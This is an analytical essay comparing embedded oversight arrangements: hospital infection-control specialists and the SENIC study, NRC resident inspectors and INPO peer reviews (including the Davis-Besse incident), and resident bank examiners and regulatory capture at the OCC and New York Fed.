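*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) revisited the plants nine years after the experiment. They had dropped about half of their new practices, though they still used far more of them than the comparison plants did. The firms most often blamed the departure of managers and a lack of directors' time. The practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms but hardly at all to other firms.

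These practices were meant to increase the firm's own profits, but many lapsed when the people responsible for them left or became too busy. A safety measure that mostly benefits outsiders would lapse even more easily, because nobody in the firm would notice a fall in output. A placement that ends after a few months may therefore need follow-up visits or a permanent employee responsible for continuing the specialist's work.

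In *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur*, Anderson and McKenzie (2022) tested whether it is better to teach business owners a skill or to supply someone who already has it. They randomly divided 753 small firms in Nigeria into five groups. One received classroom training in business skills such as marketing and finance, and another received individual consulting. A third got help hiring a worker with those skills (insourcing), a fourth got help outsourcing the tasks to a professional provider, and the fifth got no help.

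Insourcing and outsourcing both worked better than training. They did at least as well as consulting, at half the cost, and increased sales and profits over two years. An owner who gets a specialist to do the marketing does not have to master it or find the time for it. The same approach could help plants carry out the energy recommendations they refused because they had no staff for them. But the practice then depends on the specialist, so the firm must keep paying for one after the subsidy ends.

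## Infection-control specialists in American hospitals

American hospitals have paid for infection-control specialists for more than fifty years. From the 1960s, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, trained nurses and doctors to prevent infections that patients catch in hospital. Hospitals, many of them private, then employed these specialists. Unlike delegates, they had no government authority and could usually only advise, but they advised colleagues they saw every day.

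Infection-control work in American hospitals grew out of epidemics of penicillin-resistant staphylococcus in the 1950s. In 1958, a national conference endorsed hospital committees that would track infections and propose changes, according to *The National Conference on Staphylococcal Disease* in Public Health Reports. The delegates left decisions to the heads of hospital departments. They also wanted the committee and the medical staff, rather than outside inspectors, to judge whether the committee was doing any good.

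In *Control of Health-Care–Associated Infections, 1961–2011*, Dixon describes how CDC learned infection control inside hospitals before promoting its methods more widely. In 1965 it began a project at eight community hospitals. CDC doctors, nurses and microbiologists visited regularly and worked out with the staff how to recognise infections and which data would help to prevent them. Dixon thinks this made CDC's later advice more practical and more credible to other hospitals.

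Health departments couldn't afford to put their own people in every hospital, so hospitals retrained nurses and laboratory workers they already employed. Many of the first specialists took a week-long course at CDC or learned from someone who had. A staff doctor, known as the hospital epidemiologist, usually supervised them, often part-time and sometimes without pay. Retraining existing staff spread a uniform method quickly and cheaply, but few of the recruits had investigated an outbreak before. When they found a problem, they often applied published guidelines without establishing the local cause, and many of those guidelines rested on weak evidence.

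### What the specialist did each week

The nurse spent much of her time looking for infections. CDC's *Outline for Surveillance and Control of Nosocomial Infections* (1972) recommended that she check laboratory results daily and walk the wards regularly, preferably also daily. On the wards, she looked at the records of patients who had fevers, were in isolation or were taking antibiotics. Forms left for doctors and ward nurses to fill in had proved of little use.

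At least once a week, the epidemiologist went through her list, decided which cases were real infections and looked for clusters, such as two patients with the same strain. Each month the pair reported infection rates to the hospital's committee, which passed the results to the medical staff and reviewed one major procedure or policy.

CDC wanted these figures to lead to rules, such as written policies on urinary and intravenous catheters. To find out whether urinary catheters were causing infections on a ward, the nurse would record every patient, infected or not, and compare the infection rates of those with and without a catheter. If catheters seemed to be the cause, the hospital could switch to closed drainage or set up a special team to handle them, then check whether the rate fell. CDC suggested similar studies of breathing machines and lung infections. For surgical wounds, some hospitals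 gave surgeons their own patients' infection rates, so that those with poor results had a reason to reconsider their technique.

### Whether hospitals followed the advice

In 1970, CDC and the American Hospital Association reversed earlier advice and asked hospitals to stop most routine testing of floors, air and equipment for bacteria. Mallison and Haley's *Microbiologic Sampling of the Inanimate Environment in U.S. Hospitals, 1976-1977* used a survey of about 3,600 hospitals to see which had cut back by 1975.

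| The hospital's infection-control nurse | Hospitals that had cut back |
|---|---|
| None working at least 20 hours a week | 13% |
| Nurse with no training course | 19% |
| Nurse with a course from another organisation | 30% |
| Nurse with CDC's course | 41% |

Hospitals with an untrained nurse had only a slightly higher rate than hospitals with no nurse, while hospitals whose nurse had taken CDC's course had about twice the rate of those with an untrained nurse. Some of this difference is probably a selection effect, since hospitals that sent a nurse to CDC may already have been more willing to follow its advice.

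Most hospitals with a CDC-trained nurse had still not cut back on testing after five years. Some may have had little testing to cut, but the total was still nearly two million tests a year, and only 28% of them fitted the recommendations. Mallison and Haley estimated that hospitals were wasting about $15 million a year on the rest. Following the advice would have saved money and given staff less to do, so it should have been among the easiest to adopt.

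### The SENIC study

CDC also wanted to know whether the programmes prevented infections. One worry in the early 1970s was that hospitals would eventually cut programmes that had no scientific justification, according to *A journey through the past leads to a call for action*, which draws on the recollections of CDC's Robert Haley. Haley led the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control, or SENIC ("nosocomial" means hospital-acquired).

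The researchers sent a questionnaire to all American hospitals in 1976. They used the answers to give each general hospital in the study's scope separate scores for surveillance (how thoroughly it looked for infections) and control (how hard it tried to prevent them). They sorted the hospitals into 16 groups by these scores and drew 338 at random from the groups. Reviewers then looked for infections in the records of about 339,000 patients, some from 1970 and some from 1975–76.

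Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985), in *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections*, identified four components of a successful programme:

- organised surveillance and control;
- an infection-control nurse for every 250 beds;
- a trained and effective infection-control physician;
- a system for reporting wound infection rates to surgeons.

CDC's minimum in 1972 had been 20 hours of a nurse's time a week for every 250 beds, about half of what SENIC linked with success.

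Programmes with all these components reduced infection rates by 32%. In hospitals without effective programmes, rates rose by 18% between 1970 and 1976. If both figures are changes from 1970, and two hospitals each started with 100 infections, the one with the programme would have ended with 68 and the other with 118, so the programme would have led to 42% fewer infections. But Haley and colleagues also treat 32% as the share of all infections that hospitals could prevent, which suggests that the figure already compares having a programme with having none. The estimated reduction is therefore roughly a third to two-fifths.

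CDC's *Public Health Focus* reports that in the mid-1970s only 0.2% of hospitals had programmes that were effective against all four main types of infection (urinary tract, surgical wound, lung and bloodstream). At that rate, a simple random sample of 338 hospitals would include about one with such a programme. The 32% is therefore probably a combination of separate estimates for the four types, not a result observed in hospitals that were effective against all of them. Hospitals were actually preventing about 6% of the country's roughly two million infections a year.

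SENIC was an observational study, because the researchers picked the 338 hospitals at random but the hospitals had chosen their own programmes. Haley and colleagues compared changes over time and adjusted for differences between the hospitals and their patients, but the results were still open to the selection effect. A hospital that hired a trained physician in 1972 may also have been improving its nursing or its operating theatres. Another may have set up a programme because it had an unusually bad year in 1970, and its infection rate would have fallen anyway.

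The infection counts could also be biased. The reviewers relied on patients' records, and *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program on the accuracy* points out that a programme can change how complete those records are. Better recording would make the study understate the nurse's effect, much as better recording may have hidden a fall in injuries at the war plants. If doctors write down less because they expect awkward questions, the study would overstate the nurse's effect.

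CDC found that the necessary components differed by type of infection. This is slight evidence that the components themselves mattered, rather than just being signs of a well-run hospital. SENIC is good evidence that strong programmes prevented many infections, but the 32% figure is much less certain.

### Why hospitals hired them

Dixon gives SENIC most of the credit for the spread of infection control. He writes that its findings led the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, to require infection-control programmes in 1976. The dates don't fit, because SENIC was still collecting data that year. Its team had not reached a conclusion by 1980, and the main results appeared in 1985. The Joint Commission had also taken an interest in infection control long before 1976. The 1958 conference endorsed its recommendations on infections committees, and CDC's 1972 outline listed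 its requirements among the reasons to track infections.

Hospitals first adopted infection-control programmes voluntarily. A few had them in the 1960s, and many more started them in the early 1970s because administrators thought they were worthwhile. The work also offered nurses and laboratory staff a new career. Infection-control practitioners formed a professional association in 1972, and a certification scheme followed in 1980.

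The 1976 accreditation standard then made it hard for hospitals to go without an infection-control programme, because Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, accepts accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions. *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (Haley, Morgan and colleagues, 1985) compared the 1976 survey with a random sample of hospitals in 1983.

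| | 1976 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with a nurse for every 250 beds | 22% | 57% |
| Hospitals that tracked surgical wound infections | 90% | 79% |
| Hospitals that gave surgeons their own infection rates | 19% | 13% |
| Estimated share of infections prevented nationally | 6% | 9% |

The number of nurses rose after the accreditation standard and before SENIC's main results. This is consistent with accreditation driving hiring, though the numbers might have kept growing without it. But nurses alone made only a small difference. The share of hospitals with a trained physician stayed low, at 15%, and fewer surgeons received their results. Hospitals had to have a programme, but many programmes lacked the parts that SENIC linked with success.

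Hospitals gained a stronger financial motive to prevent infections in the 1980s, when Medicare changed how it paid them. Medicare had previously reimbursed hospitals for their costs, so they could recover much of what they spent treating infections acquired there. Under the new prospective payment system, it paid a fixed sum for each type of case. Hospitals could then recover only 5% of these treatment costs, according to Infection Control Today's *Developing infection control program*. In the terms of the first section, a cost that had fallen on the insurer (part of H) now fell on the hospital, so avoiding it became part of the hospital's own benefit from prevention (B).

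CDC cites estimates, in 1985 prices, that an infection-control programme cost $60,000 per 250 beds, or $243 million for all American hospitals, while the infections cost $4 billion. A programme thus paid for itself if it prevented about 6% of infections, and one that prevented 32% would save about five times its cost. SENIC's results therefore reached hospitals when they had a new financial reason to act on them. By the early 1990s, virtually every hospital had a programme.

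By then there were enough specialists to defend the rules that helped to employ them. When the Joint Commission later drafted weaker standards, a representative of the specialists' certification board objected that the draft ignored minimum education and experience for the person overseeing infection control. The Joint Commission backed off after such protests, according to *Joint Commission backs off plan to cut infection control regs*.

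Public reporting came too late to explain the hiring. Dixon dates the first state laws requiring hospitals to publish infection rates to 2002, and 28 states had such laws by 2011. He writes that Congress decided in 2008 to stop Medicare from paying hospitals extra to treat infections that patients acquired there.

These measures may still have made the specialists more effective. In two projects published in 2005 and 2006, groups of intensive-care units used fairly simple precautions to cut bloodstream infections from central lines (catheters placed in large veins) by about 65%. Nearly every hospital had employed specialists for over a decade by then, so employing them had not been enough to prevent many avoidable infections. *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper* (Talbot, Baliga and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by four professional societies, reports that these infections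 fell by almost half in the first decade of public reporting. But there is no comparison group, and hospitals were adopting the new precautions at the same time. Talbot and colleagues also warn that some hospitals concentrate on the infections they have to publish and neglect others.

### When the specialists had enough standing

Because specialists worked for the hospital, they knew the staff and could watch how people worked, which an outside official could not do as easily. Dixon also notes that hospitals sometimes saw health departments as regulators rather than colleagues. A nursing background seems to have helped too. *Comparison of surveillance and control activities* compared 107 infection-control nurses with 13 specialists from laboratories. Ward staff found the nurses more visible and available, and the nurses seemed less hesitant to correct people who washed their hands badly.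 The laboratory specialists appeared better at investigating outbreaks, although 13 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

A hospital could also give its specialists some of its own authority. CDC's 1972 outline recommended that the epidemiologist, and secondarily the nurse, have power to take emergency measures. For everyday problems they could only make recommendations. CDC insisted that the nurse needed a physician as her immediate supervisor to be effective, but few hospitals had a physician with the right training. Without that backing, a nurse had to persuade surgeons of much higher status, in hospitals that often saw their role as providing space and staff for independent doctors. This may explain why reports to surgeons became rarer while these nurses became more common, though the surveys do not establish the reason.

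Being on the payroll also has a drawback, because the hospital controls the specialist's budget. Talbot and colleagues describe programmes whose resources are constantly under threat, and physicians with so little paid time for infection control that they seem more like consultants than partners. Talbot and colleagues want programme leaders to have direct access to senior executives. Medicare requires an "active" programme but doesn't clearly define the word, and neither Medicare nor the Joint Commission specifically requires a physician leader. The Joint Commission didn't add that requirement when it rewrote its infection-control standards in 2024, four decades after SENIC identified a trained physician as essential.

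There is still little evidence on how much authority the specialists need. Talbot and colleagues favour joint leadership by a physician and an infection-control specialist, but they found no studies of that arrangement in infection control. Two of the societies behind the joint statement now recommend one specialist for every 69 to 100 beds, at least two and a half times the ratio in SENIC (cited in Reese and Crapanzano-Sigafoos, 2026, *Performance Improvement in Healthcare Facility Measles Management*). Members of these societies would fill many of the new posts.

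## Resident inspectors and peer reviewers at nuclear plants

Government inspectors work inside nuclear plants, and a plant can't overrule them the way a hospital can overrule its infection-control nurse. Their agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can make a plant correct a violation or shut down. American plants also deal with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which their owners founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO has no legal power and relies on pressure from other operators.

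### What a resident inspector can do

Government inspectors used to travel from five regional offices and spent about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to *Is It Working*, a summary of a government audit. In June 1974, the government began a two-year trial that assigned two inspectors to live or work near four sites. The commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved resident inspectors after a study in 1977 and began with 20 sites. The NRC dates the programme's launch to 1978, so the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not prompt it. By 2022 there were about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

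Some recruits come from the Navy's nuclear programme or the nuclear industry, and others straight from college. They train alongside experienced inspectors and at a technical centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. They must then pass an examination by a board of at least three people. NRC pays residents on a special salary scale, with extra money for relocating and staying in the job. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports that an audit by NRC's inspector general found most residents felt properly trained. But they wanted more office help, because assistants could work only ten hours a week and paperwork took time from inspections.

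A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires a plant to give the NRC's resident inspectors a private, rent-free office with full access to the facility (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Once they have met the identification, security and radiation requirements, the rule also entitles them to "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees (FindLaw).

On a typical day, a resident might visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch a repair and check whether the plant has fixed problems it found earlier. Residents sometimes inspect at night or at weekends. Employees can bring safety concerns to the resident. The NRC publishes the residents' assessments every quarter.

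When a resident reports a problem, the NRC decides whether it is more than minor and, if so, grades how much it matters for safety. The lowest grade, green, means very low significance. Higher grades can lead to more inspections. The plant must correct every violation.

In February 2026, sensors detected raised radiation in the air of a work area at Palisades, a closed Michigan plant that its owner was preparing to restart. Staff took only some of the required precautions and didn't alert the radiation protection manager. They also dismissed high readings from workers' lapel monitors as cross-contamination without properly checking. The NRC found two violations of very low significance and imposed no penalty. The company said it had found the root cause and strengthened its procedures, oversight and staffing, according to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow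 regulations on radiation exposure* (2026).

The law requires plants to correct violations, so a high correction rate is weak evidence that the inspectors are useful. Better measures are whether they notice the most dangerous problems and whether the plant's corrections remove the causes.

NRC also tries to keep residents independent. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* (2025) requires each resident to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and a manager to assess the resident's objectivity every year. The seven-year limit applies to a single plant, so a resident can spend a whole career moving between plants. Senior NRC managers ask plant managers for feedback on how the regulatory programme is working at their site. This can expose an unfair inspector, but it also lets plant managers complain about a strict one.

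### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid had eaten through 6.63 inches of steel over an area of 20 to 30 square inches, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining. The lining was not designed to hold in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water, but it had done so. If it had burst, the reactor would have started losing coolant.

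The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. A nozzle through the lid had cracked, and the leaking water had left acid on the steel. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the plant for neglecting safety problems, and NRC for failing to put together what it knew about the plant. It also blamed NRC, the plant and the wider industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks elsewhere.

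Lack of access explains very little of this failure. The NRC had known about signs of leakage for years and had looked into some of them separately. The senior resident inspector learned of acid deposits on the lid in spring 2000 but didn't tell his supervisor or investigate further. The leak could have been too small for the plant's instruments to measure, and a visual check couldn't establish how far a nozzle had cracked. But the plant's own engineers faced the same limits, so giving the residents more access would not have removed them.

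Misinterpretation of the deposits explains more. NRC and the industry expected leaking water to turn to steam and leave dry boric acid crystals, which do little harm to steel. Tests had shown that boric acid in solution could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but few people at NRC knew the results. At that rate, acid would get through the lid in about 20 months, slightly less than the time between when the resident found the deposits and when workers found the hole. In 1993, the industry had assured NRC that plants would notice acid damage long before it became dangerous, and NRC agreed without checking how well the plants looked for it. An inspector who shared this belief would have seen little reason to call his supervisor, even if he was entirely independent of the plant.

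NRC's regional managers were also preoccupied with other plants that had worse records, and nobody connected the separate signs of a leak. NRC's current manual may make it harder to connect such signs. In it, NRC tells managers to ensure that inspectors do not "track or trend" minor issues, an instruction it emphasised in a 2005 revision, three years after the discovery at Davis-Besse. Tracking small problems is one way to notice that they have a common cause, although the instruction may keep inspectors from wasting time on trivia.

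NRC also failed to use its power when it did see a danger. In 1993, it encouraged the industry to develop better ways to detect small nozzle leaks, but by 2002 plants had not installed systems designed to do this. NRC had left the decision to the industry, as CDC, another respected government body, had left routine testing to hospitals that ignored its advice.

In 2001, after inspectors found severe nozzle cracks at the Oconee plant, NRC recommended that the plants most at risk inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor the following spring. NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant down, but then let it run until 16 February 2002 with extra precautions. The threat of an order made FirstEnergy inspect earlier than it had planned, whereas years of encouragement had not got the detectors installed. But even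 a regulator that can close a plant may compromise when the owner insists that waiting is safe.

The task force made 51 recommendations to NRC, and NRC's senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. NRC was not satisfied that FirstEnergy had fixed the organisational problems behind the incident until 2009, after reviews that covered 20 assessments by outside organisations.

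### Fewer hours of inspection

The NRC is cutting the time it spends on inspections. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to identify improvements to its oversight, and in May 2025 the president ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. In July 2025, the NRC told its inspectors to check the minimum number of items each procedure allows. They had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum.

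In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed larger cuts, which the commissioners approved in March. Together with the 2025 change and proposed changes to security inspections, they would reduce routine inspection by 38%. A site with two pressurised-water reactors, the type used at Davis-Besse, would receive about 1,250 hours a year, down from about 2,012.

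Each existing plant keeps at least two residents, but they will take on some of the work of regional specialists. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) calls for extra training for residents where needed. A team will inspect a plant's engineering every three years instead of annually. NRC will also record fewer findings of very low significance, though NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says plants must still correct every violation. Inspectors will spend fewer hours on some activities, including the review of boric acid corrosion, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse.

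The NRC's staff argue that the plants need less inspection because they have become safer. The number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. Since 2020, the plants have had about half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the early 2000s. The staff credit plant modifications and better maintenance, among other causes.

These encouraging improvements happened while inspection hours fell by only 7%, so they don't show how plants will perform after a cut of 38%. A fall in findings would not prove that plants were performing well either, because the NRC finds fewer problems when it inspects less. Its inspectors recorded unusually few in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and more as inspections recovered. NRC staff recognised some of this measure's weaknesses and relied more on accident warnings and shutdowns.

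Residents may also get less help from experienced colleagues. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The commissioners have asked for an assessment of the combined changes, with a target date of December 2028. The staff can restore inspections if safety declines significantly, but a plant can deteriorate for years before anyone notices, as Davis-Besse did.

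### Pressure from other operators

INPO's founders oversaw it but also gave it the authority to press them to change. They helped to write its standards and committed themselves to meeting them, according to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, which lists 27 members. INPO sends teams to observe plants at work, with some members on loan from other operators. Like the wartime safety men, the borrowed staff know the job from their own workplaces and can take good ideas home. After the visit, INPO gives the plant a confidential rating.

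The rating matters partly because other operators learn of it. In a closed session at INPO's yearly conference for senior executives, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The head of a company near the bottom must face colleagues who run similar plants and are unlikely to accept that the standard is impossible to meet.

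Those colleagues also have something to lose, because a bad accident at one plant can turn the public and the government against every plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) takes its title from this shared risk, and attributes much of the industry's improvement after Three Mile Island to this kind of self-regulation. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives the same risk as his reason for reaching out to new operators.

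The model from the first section helps show when peers will apply pressure. In its example, a firm would lose $4 million by adopting a practice that spares outsiders $20 million of harm. If $8 million of that harm would fall on other operators, through lost public support and new rules, the industry gains $4 million from the practice, so the other operators have a reason to press for it. If only $2 million would fall on them, the industry loses $2 million, even though society still gains. We should therefore expect INPO to push hardest against accidents that would damage the whole industry. It has less reason to push against harm that stays local and attracts little attention, such as a slightly higher radiation dose for a few workers.

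Insurance can add a financial reward. Plant owners insure their property through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. In the example above, a premium reduction of more than $4 million would make the practice profitable for the firm. But an insurer that covers damage to the plant has little reason to charge for harm to the neighbours, so its discount encourages the owner to account for the plant's own expected losses much more than for harm to the public.

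Conditions in the nuclear industry make this cooperation easier. Most utilities have traditionally served their own regions and competed little with one another. Their reactors are similar and contain few trade secrets, so an operator gives away little by admitting another utility's engineer. Firms competing for customers would find this harder, and that difference matters when *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power for AI companies. Cooperation may also become harder in the nuclear industry itself. Place says that INPO has had little communication with some developers of new reactors, many of whom are working on very small ones. An accident at one of their plants could still hurt the rest of the industry.

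### Would INPO work without the regulator?

NRC and INPO aim at different standards and use different kinds of pressure.

| | NRC's resident inspectors | INPO's visiting teams |
|---|---|---|
| What do they ask for? | Compliance with the law | Performance above the legal minimum |
| How long are they at the plant? | All year | For periodic visits |
| Why does the plant respond? | NRC can impose penalties or shut it down | Other operators and the insurer take notice |
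| Who sees the results? | The public, through regular reports | The plant and INPO, with rankings shown to chief executives |

In theory, the NRC should be better at getting a reluctant plant to adopt an expensive measure, provided that a rule requires it. INPO should be better at improving habits that are hard to write into law, such as how carefully managers question their engineers. The available figures aren't enough to test this. Every plant was subject to both bodies during the decline in accident warnings since 2000, so there is no comparison group of plants subject to only one. Outsiders also can't calculate how often plants adopt INPO's recommendations, because INPO doesn't publish the recommendations it makes to each plant.

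INPO would probably still have some effect without NRC, because executives would care about their reputation among colleagues, the insurer could charge more for a badly run plant, and many good practices prevent expensive breakdowns. But a company willing to put up with embarrassment and higher premiums could ignore the practices that don't prevent such breakdowns. Operators are also "hostages" of each other partly because NRC can respond to an accident at one plant with costly rules for all, which gives them a stronger reason to watch each other.

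The regulator also depends on INPO for some of its work. NRC relies, for example, on INPO's accreditation of plants' training programmes. The commissioners want staff to review the agreement between the two bodies after the assessment due in 2028. Relying on INPO saves effort, but it can lead both bodies to miss the same problem. INPO had existed for more than two decades when workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, which neither peer pressure nor government inspection had prevented. Engineers and regulators in the industry had both believed that the acid deposits were harmless.

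### The case for and against secrecy

People who live near a plant can read the NRC's inspection reports, but they can't find out whether INPO considers the plant one of the worst in the country. Journalists, local officials and investors, who might put pressure on the owner if they knew, can't find out either. Secrecy also makes capture hard to detect, because outsiders can't compare INPO's recommendations over time.

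Defenders of this secrecy usually argue that it encourages candour. An engineer is more likely to tell a visiting colleague that staff routinely skip a procedure if the admission won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. OSHA separates its consultants from its inspectors for a similar reason. Publishing the ratings could also lead operators to argue over every grade and press INPO for generous ones.

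Encouraging candour is a better reason to keep employees' statements confidential than to keep INPO's conclusions confidential. INPO could protect its interview notes and still publish how many serious recommendations it made across the industry and how many remained unresolved after a year. Outsiders could then judge whether peer pressure was working, without any individual being exposed. Publishing each plant's rating would give its neighbours more information, but it would also give the plant a stronger reason to hide problems from the visiting team. The case for keeping those ratings secret is fairly good because the NRC already has a resident inspector on site and publishes its findings. It would be much weaker in an industry where the confidential review was the only one.

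## Bank examiners stationed at large banks

The US government also stations inspectors, called examiners, inside the country's largest banks. Like the NRC's resident inspectors, they work for agencies that can compel a firm to change. But supervisors can know about a weakness for years before using that power, as happened before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is the main supervisor of large national banks, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervises the companies that own them. The OCC's *2008 Annual Report* says that the agency assigned teams of resident examiners full-time to individual large and midsize banks and supervised small banks from a network of local offices. In December 2017, 517 OCC examiners worked inside large banks, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had roughly 200 more, according to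 American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site*. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has about 150 resident inspectors for the whole nuclear industry.

Examiners assess a large bank over a cycle of 12 or 18 months, according to *Bank Supervision* (2019), an article by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They rate the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a change in interest rates. The rating system is called CAMELS, after the initials, and each rating runs from 1 (the best) to 5.

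Between these ratings, resident examiners talk to managers and directors and use the bank's own information systems. At the OCC, the lead examiner also writes to the bank every quarter to summarise the team's work and list the most urgent problems. Bankers told reviewers in 2013 that they liked the close contact and found the letters useful.

### From a private finding to an order

An examiner who finds a weakness first reports it to the bank in private. Such a finding is formally called a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. If the bank doesn't correct the problem, the regulator can lower its rating or write a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank commits to specific corrections. The next steps are formal orders and penalties.

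Some rating downgrades bring automatic legal restrictions on a bank, which gives examiners a reason to hesitate. In a review of the OCC's work (OCC, 2013), staff admitted that some examiners were reluctant to downgrade a bank from 2 to 3 when they thought the restrictions inappropriate, and said that a borderline bank was known as a "dirty 2".

Suppose overlooking a weak bank does three times as much damage as wrongly downgrading a sound one. An examiner should then downgrade a bank once the chance that it is weak exceeds 25%. If a downgrade triggers automatic restrictions that triple the damage from a wrongful downgrade, the threshold rises to 50%. Harsh penalties can therefore make examiners lenient even if they have no sympathy for the bank.

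The reviewers were current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, led by a former International Monetary Fund official. They preferred their own countries' approach, in which supervisors choose a response to suit each case and colleagues check it for consistency. They believed this discretion gave them more influence over banks. Big banks in all three countries had come through the 2007–09 financial crisis well, but that could have had many causes besides supervision.

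### The evidence of capture

After the financial crisis, the New York Fed wanted to know why its supervisors hadn't done more to prevent it. In 2009, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate (Beim 2014, Senate testimony). Many of the New York Fed staff Beim's team interviewed believed that supervisors had shown "excessive deference" to banks, and so had looked less hard for problems and pressed less hard for corrections. Resident examiners relied on good relations with bankers to get information, and often thought that avoiding confrontation would help.

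One supervisor told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote. Senior officials asked him to remove it, but he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

These interviews are good evidence of how the New York Fed's staff saw their workplace, but weaker evidence that capture changed what happened at the banks. People who have just lived through a crisis may exaggerate how timid they were beforehand. The supervisor's remark also doesn't fit well with the usual explanation of capture, that examiners slowly grow fond of the bankers they see every day. If capture set in within three weeks, newcomers were probably learning deference from their own colleagues, and moving examiners to a different bank every few years would do little to prevent that.

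Beim's report became public because of a lawsuit by Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner assigned to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She claimed that the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to withdraw negative findings about Goldman. She also said that she had followed Beim's recommendations and the New York Fed had not, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). Segarra had secretly recorded meetings at the Fed, and her recordings prompted members of Congress to demand more independent examiners. A court dismissed her case.

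The dismissal doesn't settle whether her account was accurate. If it was, the pressure to soften her findings came from her superiors rather than the bankers she worked near, so working from a government building would not have protected her. In 2015, a Goldman banker pleaded guilty to accepting stolen documents from a friend at the New York Fed. That friendship did harm, but through a leak rather than lenient supervision.

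GAO auditors warned in *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) that the Federal Reserve had not finished its system for managing its own risks, which could leave it less able to deal with capture in its programme for the largest firms. The OCC had done more. GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) reported that the OCC treated capture as a risk to the whole agency, checked its staff's finances for conflicts of interest, and had other staff review examination findings before the bank received them.

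But the OCC did not require examiners or managers to record important discussions with bankers, and its policy was to delete drafts of some supervisory documents. Without those records, an auditor can't tell whether an examiner dropped a finding because the evidence was weak or because the bank objected.

### The plan to move examiners out

The foreign supervisors who reviewed the OCC in 2013 objected to housing examiners at banks for two reasons. Examiners at different banks rarely talked to one another, and some below the most senior level had worked at the same bank for many years. These long-serving examiners could become too familiar with the bank's middle managers. They could also lose their sense of what was normal elsewhere and "simply assume an institution's controls are adequate". Even an examiner hostile to the bank can make that assumption, because someone who has seen only one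 bank can't easily tell that it is unusual.

The reviewers recommended moving most resident examiners into shared OCC offices and rotating all examiners between banks. Lead examiners already changed banks every five years, and bankers said these moves were disruptive but worthwhile. The following year, Comptroller Thomas Curry, the head of the OCC, announced he would reduce the number of resident examiners and put those who remained on a five-year rotation, according to American Banker's *OCC plans to rotate resident examiners at large banks*.

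Little of this had happened when supervisors from the same three countries returned in 2016. They found that most examiners on the teams for individual banks still worked at the banks (OCC, 2016). A larger share of the large-bank staff worked in shared offices, but mainly because the OCC had built up a separate group of specialists there. The new rotation policy let examiners change work within one bank's team, so it did not broaden their experience of other banks. It also excluded staff covered by union bargaining.

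The OCC treated what was in effect free advice from outside specialists much as factories treat an energy audit. It readily wrote a statement of its priorities and expanded its group of specialists, but made slow progress on the recommendation that meant moving hundreds of people. The follow-up also shows that a count of adopted recommendations can overstate adoption. In 2013, the reviewers had asked the OCC to consider making CAMELS ratings more flexible, perhaps by splitting the 2 rating. The OCC left the ratings unchanged and set up a watch list of deteriorating banks. The reviewers noted that it had not adopted the finer scale, but still marked the recommendation "Fully Implemented".

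Joseph Otting, a former banker, became Comptroller in late 2017 and cancelled the move in his second week. The OCC cited the price of office space in Manhattan and the time examiners would lose travelling to and from the banks. Otting also argued that rotation and other reforms already protected against capture. Keith Noreika, the acting Comptroller before him, thought the move made sense in cheaper cities such as Pittsburgh. Noreika doubted that working in a bank made examiners sympathetic to it. When he was a lawyer for banks, he had found the examiners' offices to be "entirely sacred space" and couldn't even eat lunch with them.

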